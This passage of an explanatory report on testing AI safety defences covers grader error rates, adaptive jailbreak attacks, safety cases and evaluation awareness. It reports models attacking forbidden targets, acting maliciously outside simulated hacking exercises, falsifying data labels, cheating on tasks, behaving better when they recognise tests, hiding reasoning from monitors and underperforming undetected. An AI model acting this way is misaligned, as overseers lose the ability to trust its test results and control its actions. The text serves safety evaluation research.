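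A defence that changes during development also needs fresh labels. Yang and colleagues improved their defence automatically by revising its instructions in response to a grader's verdicts and explanations. In repeated runs with the model GLM-5, the measured attack success rate fell from 48% to 10% on the types of attack used for the revisions, and from 61% to 12% on types they held back. The held-back attacks test whether the defence works beyond the examples that shaped it. But if a grader with the same weaknesses also scored the final runs, only labels on runs with the finished defence can show whether the revisions exploited the grader's mistakes.

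If researchers save the responses and their human labels, they can test a new version of the grader on them, paying only for the model calls, and compare its TPR and FPR with the old version's. But a new defence produces new responses, and people have to read and label some of those.

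## What a claim that a safety measure works requires

Once the invented company has corrected its grader's errors, it can report that the filter cut the true success rate of its 100 attacks from 60% to 10%. It would probably rather say that the filter works. That could mean any of four things, which need increasing amounts of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The filter stopped 82 of these 100 attacks, according to this grader | Saved responses and verdicts, and a check that the attacks reached the model |
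| The filter lowers the true success rate of these attacks | Human labels from the filtered and unfiltered systems, with error bars that include the grader's errors |
| The filter withstands attackers within a stated threat model | Adaptive attacks by people with the skill, time and access that the threat model allows, or a design that rules the attacks out |
| The filter makes deployment acceptably safe | Estimates of how many people would attack, how much the answers would help them and what harm would follow, and a decision about how much risk is acceptable |

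A measured attack success rate supports only the claim in the top row. The claim about deployment also depends on many things besides the filter. For example, a deployment might be acceptably safe even though a determined attacker can beat the filter, because the company closes suspicious accounts quickly. A filter that withstands everyone in the threat model can still leave the deployment unsafe if the threat model omits the people who would cause the harm.

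Developers often make several of these claims at once. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a claim about the attacks that OpenAI and its partners tried. According to the longer testing report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch, which is a claim about deployment. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

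Two results for prompt injection show how much a claim can depend on the choice of attacks. In OpenAI's own test, resistance to injections in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, making failures about 18 times rarer. On 1,810 attacks chosen by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, a threefold reduction. Both results suggest that Astra is harder to hijack. But OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used in its own test, so Gray Swan's figures are probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

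### Refuting and supporting a claim of robustness

Suppose a developer claims that no attack within the threat model can beat its defence. If a tester uses the grader to find one response that appears to meet the success criterion, and a person reads it and confirms that it does, the claim is false. The grader's error rates don't affect this conclusion, because the grader only helped the tester find the response.

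Supporting the claim is harder, because the grader must have been right about the attacks it marked as failed. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 attacks and the grader marks none as successful. If the grader's TPR is 90% and its errors are independent, it would miss both of two successful attacks only 1% of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that there was at most one. With a TPR of 50%, there could have been four, and with a TPR of 10%, there could have been 28. If the TPR is zero, as when the same classifier serves as filter and grader, all 1,000 attacks could have succeeded.

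A researcher can show that a defence fails even with a poor grader, but a developer needs a better one to show that it works. Nasr and colleagues refuted claims of robustness by checking their successful attacks by hand. To show that a defence had held, they would also have had to check the attacks graded as failures.

A confirmed success refutes the developer's claim only if it falls within the threat model. If the developer claims only to withstand attackers who get ten attempts before losing their accounts, a success on the 5,000th attempt from one account doesn't refute that claim. A single success also can't refute a claim that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. That claim concerns a rate, so both kinds of grader error matter again.

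The same asymmetry applies when the danger is that a model will take harmful actions on its own initiative. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that they had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Six days after publishing the system card, it added a more general warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

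A different test did produce failures. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra carried out malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. No real systems were involved. The 2 cases refute a claim that Astra always obeys an explicit restriction in such simulations.

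It is less clear what the results show about real systems, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. The institute accepts that the results are notably weaker evidence about real behaviour if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation. But the institute also points to past security incidents in which models from other companies wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting.

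### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in use. This evaluation awareness can make a safety measure look effective even if the grader is right about every response. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let u be its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise the test, and v its rate when it does. Then

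rate in the test = (1 − q) × u + q × v.

If the model recognises real use, its rate there will be close to u. Suppose u is 10% and v is zero, and safety training raises q from 20% to 80% but changes nothing else. The rate in the test falls from 8% to 2%, while the rate in real use stays at 10%.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of anti-scheming training. Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The researchers compared how often models took covert actions before and after the training, and found that the rate fell. Part of the fall could have come from models learning to avoid covert actions, and part from models recognising the tests. Comparing the two overall rates can't separate these causes.

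In 2026 OpenAI tried to get closer to u by making its tests resemble real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and removed the final turn from each conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each wrote a new final turn, with another language model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's as seriously misaligned, a fall of 53%. The difference of 39 is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

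OpenAI then searched the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, for signs that they suspected a test. It found such signs in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Among tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The suspicions the models wrote down therefore don't explain the improvement, although they may have had others they didn't write down.

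As another check on realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one original and one simulated with Astra, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50% of the time, so the simulation was convincing but imperfect. OpenAI considers this check more informative about evaluation awareness than the comparison with the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models.

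For some other tests, OpenAI used a monitor to look for "oversight gaming", where a model appears to behave well because of its reasoning about how people will grade or watch it. This is narrower than evaluation awareness, since a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor interprets the written reasoning and can't establish what caused the behaviour.

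According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra often said it suspected an evaluation and the testing period was three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra said it suspected an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

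If Astra recognised the test in half the runs and behaved well in all of those, its rate of falsifying labels in the other half would be about 0.34%, still far below Sol's 36%. For Astra's underlying rate to match Sol's, it would have to recognise the test and behave well in about 99.5% of runs, often without writing that it had recognised it. Explaining the result on this one task that way requires a strong assumption. But Apollo used only six simulated environments, and a model that doesn't falsify labels may still deceive people in other ways.

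Awareness that a model doesn't write down is more plausible for Astra than for earlier models. OpenAI found that, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra writes shorter chains of thought, includes less information that would incriminate it, and can control their content much better. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none.

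These changes could also have affected the count of serious flags. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. If false alarms were negligible and the two models misbehaved equally often, a fall in the monitor's TPR from 90% to 42% would explain the whole drop from 73 flags to 34. In separate tests, OpenAI found that monitors with access to everything Astra wrote and did were generally less able to detect its misbehaviour than Sol's, so part of the drop may come from the grader. With so few turns flagged, false alarms could matter too, since an FPR of 0.06% alone would produce about 33 flags. The four flagged Astra turns that OpenAI describes in detail look genuine, so it is unlikely that all the flags were false.

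METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, anticipated this difficulty in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. Astra misbehaved less in most of OpenAI's comparisons, and its reasoning was harder to monitor. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests that instructed it to, which doesn't show that it hides misbehaviour in ordinary use. But either better behaviour or better concealment would lower the rate of detected misbehaviour, and METR argues that telling them apart requires deep access to a developer's internal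 systems.

### Where a grader error enters a safety case

To claim that a deployment is acceptably safe, a developer has to connect its test results to the harm people might do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a UK Ministry of Defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

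In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) construct a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that, with its safeguards in place, the model adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. The safeguards include refusal training, filters, account bans and rapid repair of known weaknesses.

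Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the work a novice would need help with. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The developer plots how many requests each red team member has fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards, adding time for the accounts a real attacker would have lost.

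These curves give E(r), the extra time an attacker needs to get r requests answered. Clymer and colleagues feed it into a model of risk:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. If a person using the unprotected model makes Q requests per day, r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days, so the same person needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success. This reduces the expected harm because some people give up before then. The developer subtracts the harm expected if it released no model and compares the remainder with its threshold.

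A grader error enters through E(r). Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five per day, so the work takes 20 days with the unprotected model. Getting past the safeguards really takes 0.3 days per answer, which adds 30 days, for a total of 50. If the grader recognises only half of the useful answers, the red team appears to need 0.6 days for each, and the estimated total rises to 80 days. Suppose also that 30% of attackers would persist for 50 days and 12% for 80, and that nobody could succeed without the model. If everyone who finishes has the same chance of success, the developer will estimate the risk at 40% of its true value.

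False positives have the opposite effect. They make the safeguards look quicker to beat, so the developer overestimates the risk and may restrict a model that was safe enough. Clymer and colleagues warn about evaluations that raise false alarms in this way, but they attribute the false alarms to overly cautious assumptions and don't discuss grading errors.

The developer in the example pays red team members large sums for getting past the safeguards. This gives some protection against missed successes, because a member who has obtained a useful answer has a reason to dispute a verdict of failure. But members may lack the technical knowledge to recognise a useful answer, and they gain nothing by disputing a false success.

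A grader that misses successful attacks can also delay the response to a new one. The developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct the deployment within a month of finding that risk is about to exceed the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulate a case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, and risk passes the threshold three months later. The developer therefore has two months to notice the jailbreak. If the grader marked answers obtained with it as failures for longer than that, the developer would act too late.

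The argument depends on the main test being conservative, meaning that it doesn't overstate how well the safeguards work. Clymer and colleagues list four supporting claims: the requests are representative, the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, the red team is more capable than a typical novice attacker, and the model behaves in the test as it will in use. None covers grading accuracy. A developer could add a fifth claim, that the grader doesn't understate how much the answers help, and support it by having experts label a sample of answers, including some the grader marked as unhelpful.

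The claim about the model's behaviour needs stronger support in 2026 than it did in May 2025, because a developer can no longer assume that a model is unable to fake good behaviour in tests. Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons not to worry about such faking. The first, that a model is unlikely to have aims that would be served by helping a novice cause large-scale harm, still seems reasonable. The second was that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. OpenAI has since found that Astra, when instructed to underperform on tests without being caught, could do so in ways that its monitors mostly missed.

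Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Uncertainty about the number of attempts or the damage from each could easily exceed the 2.5-fold error in the example. But a developer can measure its grader's errors by having people label responses, while it can only ask experts to estimate how many people will attempt an attack.

### What developers have to show and what they disclose

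European law gives developers a reason to check whether their tests are valid. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm. The EU Code of Practice sets out a way to meet this requirement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies that follow it comply with the Act.

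The Code requires signatories to test models with methods at least as good as the state of the art, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These methods must minimise the risk of missing what a model can do and the risk that the model deceives its testers. They must also match the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. These requirements support using adaptive attacks and checking for evaluation awareness when testing a defence.

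METR (2025) published framework wording, drawn from the Code, that commits a developer to scientific standards of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means a result reflects what happened in the test rather than how the testers measured it. External validity means the result holds outside the test, and reproducibility means others can repeat it. An unchecked grader threatens internal validity, and weak attacks or evaluation awareness threaten external validity. The wording doesn't set a maximum error rate for graders, so a developer has to decide how much checking is enough.

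OpenAI's system card for Astra gives far more detail about the attacks than about the graders. In the jailbreak tests without production filters, half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI also used adaptive attackers over several turns of conversation, and counted the model as successful only if it avoided giving unsafe help in every attempt. It scored responses on whether they could meaningfully help with the harmful request. But the system card's description of these tests doesn't identify the grader or give its true or false positive rate. Without those rates, a reader can't tell whether the results with many attempts understate or overstate the model's safety.

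The same gap affects an outside test of Astra's biological safeguards. The research organisation SecureBio found that the protected system refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. The 82.9% includes "soft" refusals, which are responses that several language models judged not to substantively answer the request. If these models mistook some useful answers for soft refusals, the refusal rate is too high. OpenAI reports the results without an error rate for these judges.

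OpenAI does say that specialists in biology and cybersecurity validated the test examples for its misuse monitor. But the monitor is part of the defence, so their work helps to show how well it recognises dangerous conversations, not how accurate the graders in the jailbreak tests are.

Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the task well. Some attempts may therefore have obtained forbidden help without meeting the criteria. In separate automated searches with privileged access, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and it added protections against them.

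OpenAI was more open about measurement error elsewhere in the card. When a monitor seemed to miss misbehaviour in one test, staff read the records and found that most of the apparent misses were faults in the evaluation, such as disagreements between the monitor and the grader. OpenAI also scored its tests of biological knowledge in two ways, because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. On one test, Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong and 90% when they counted as right. The threshold for concern was 80%, so whether Astra crossed it depended on how refusals were scored.

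METR had faced a more extreme case in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden shortcuts, and METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same set-up. It published the result under three scoring rules:

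| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR didn't treat any of them as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Even the standard rule depends on how much cheating METR detected, because any it missed counted as success.

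METR still judged from other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The developer of a defence could follow the same practice by reporting the attack success rate three ways, with disputed responses counted as successes, counted as failures, and excluded, and saying which conclusions hold in all three cases.

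METR also disclosed the limits of its independence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result and understood the review to be a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
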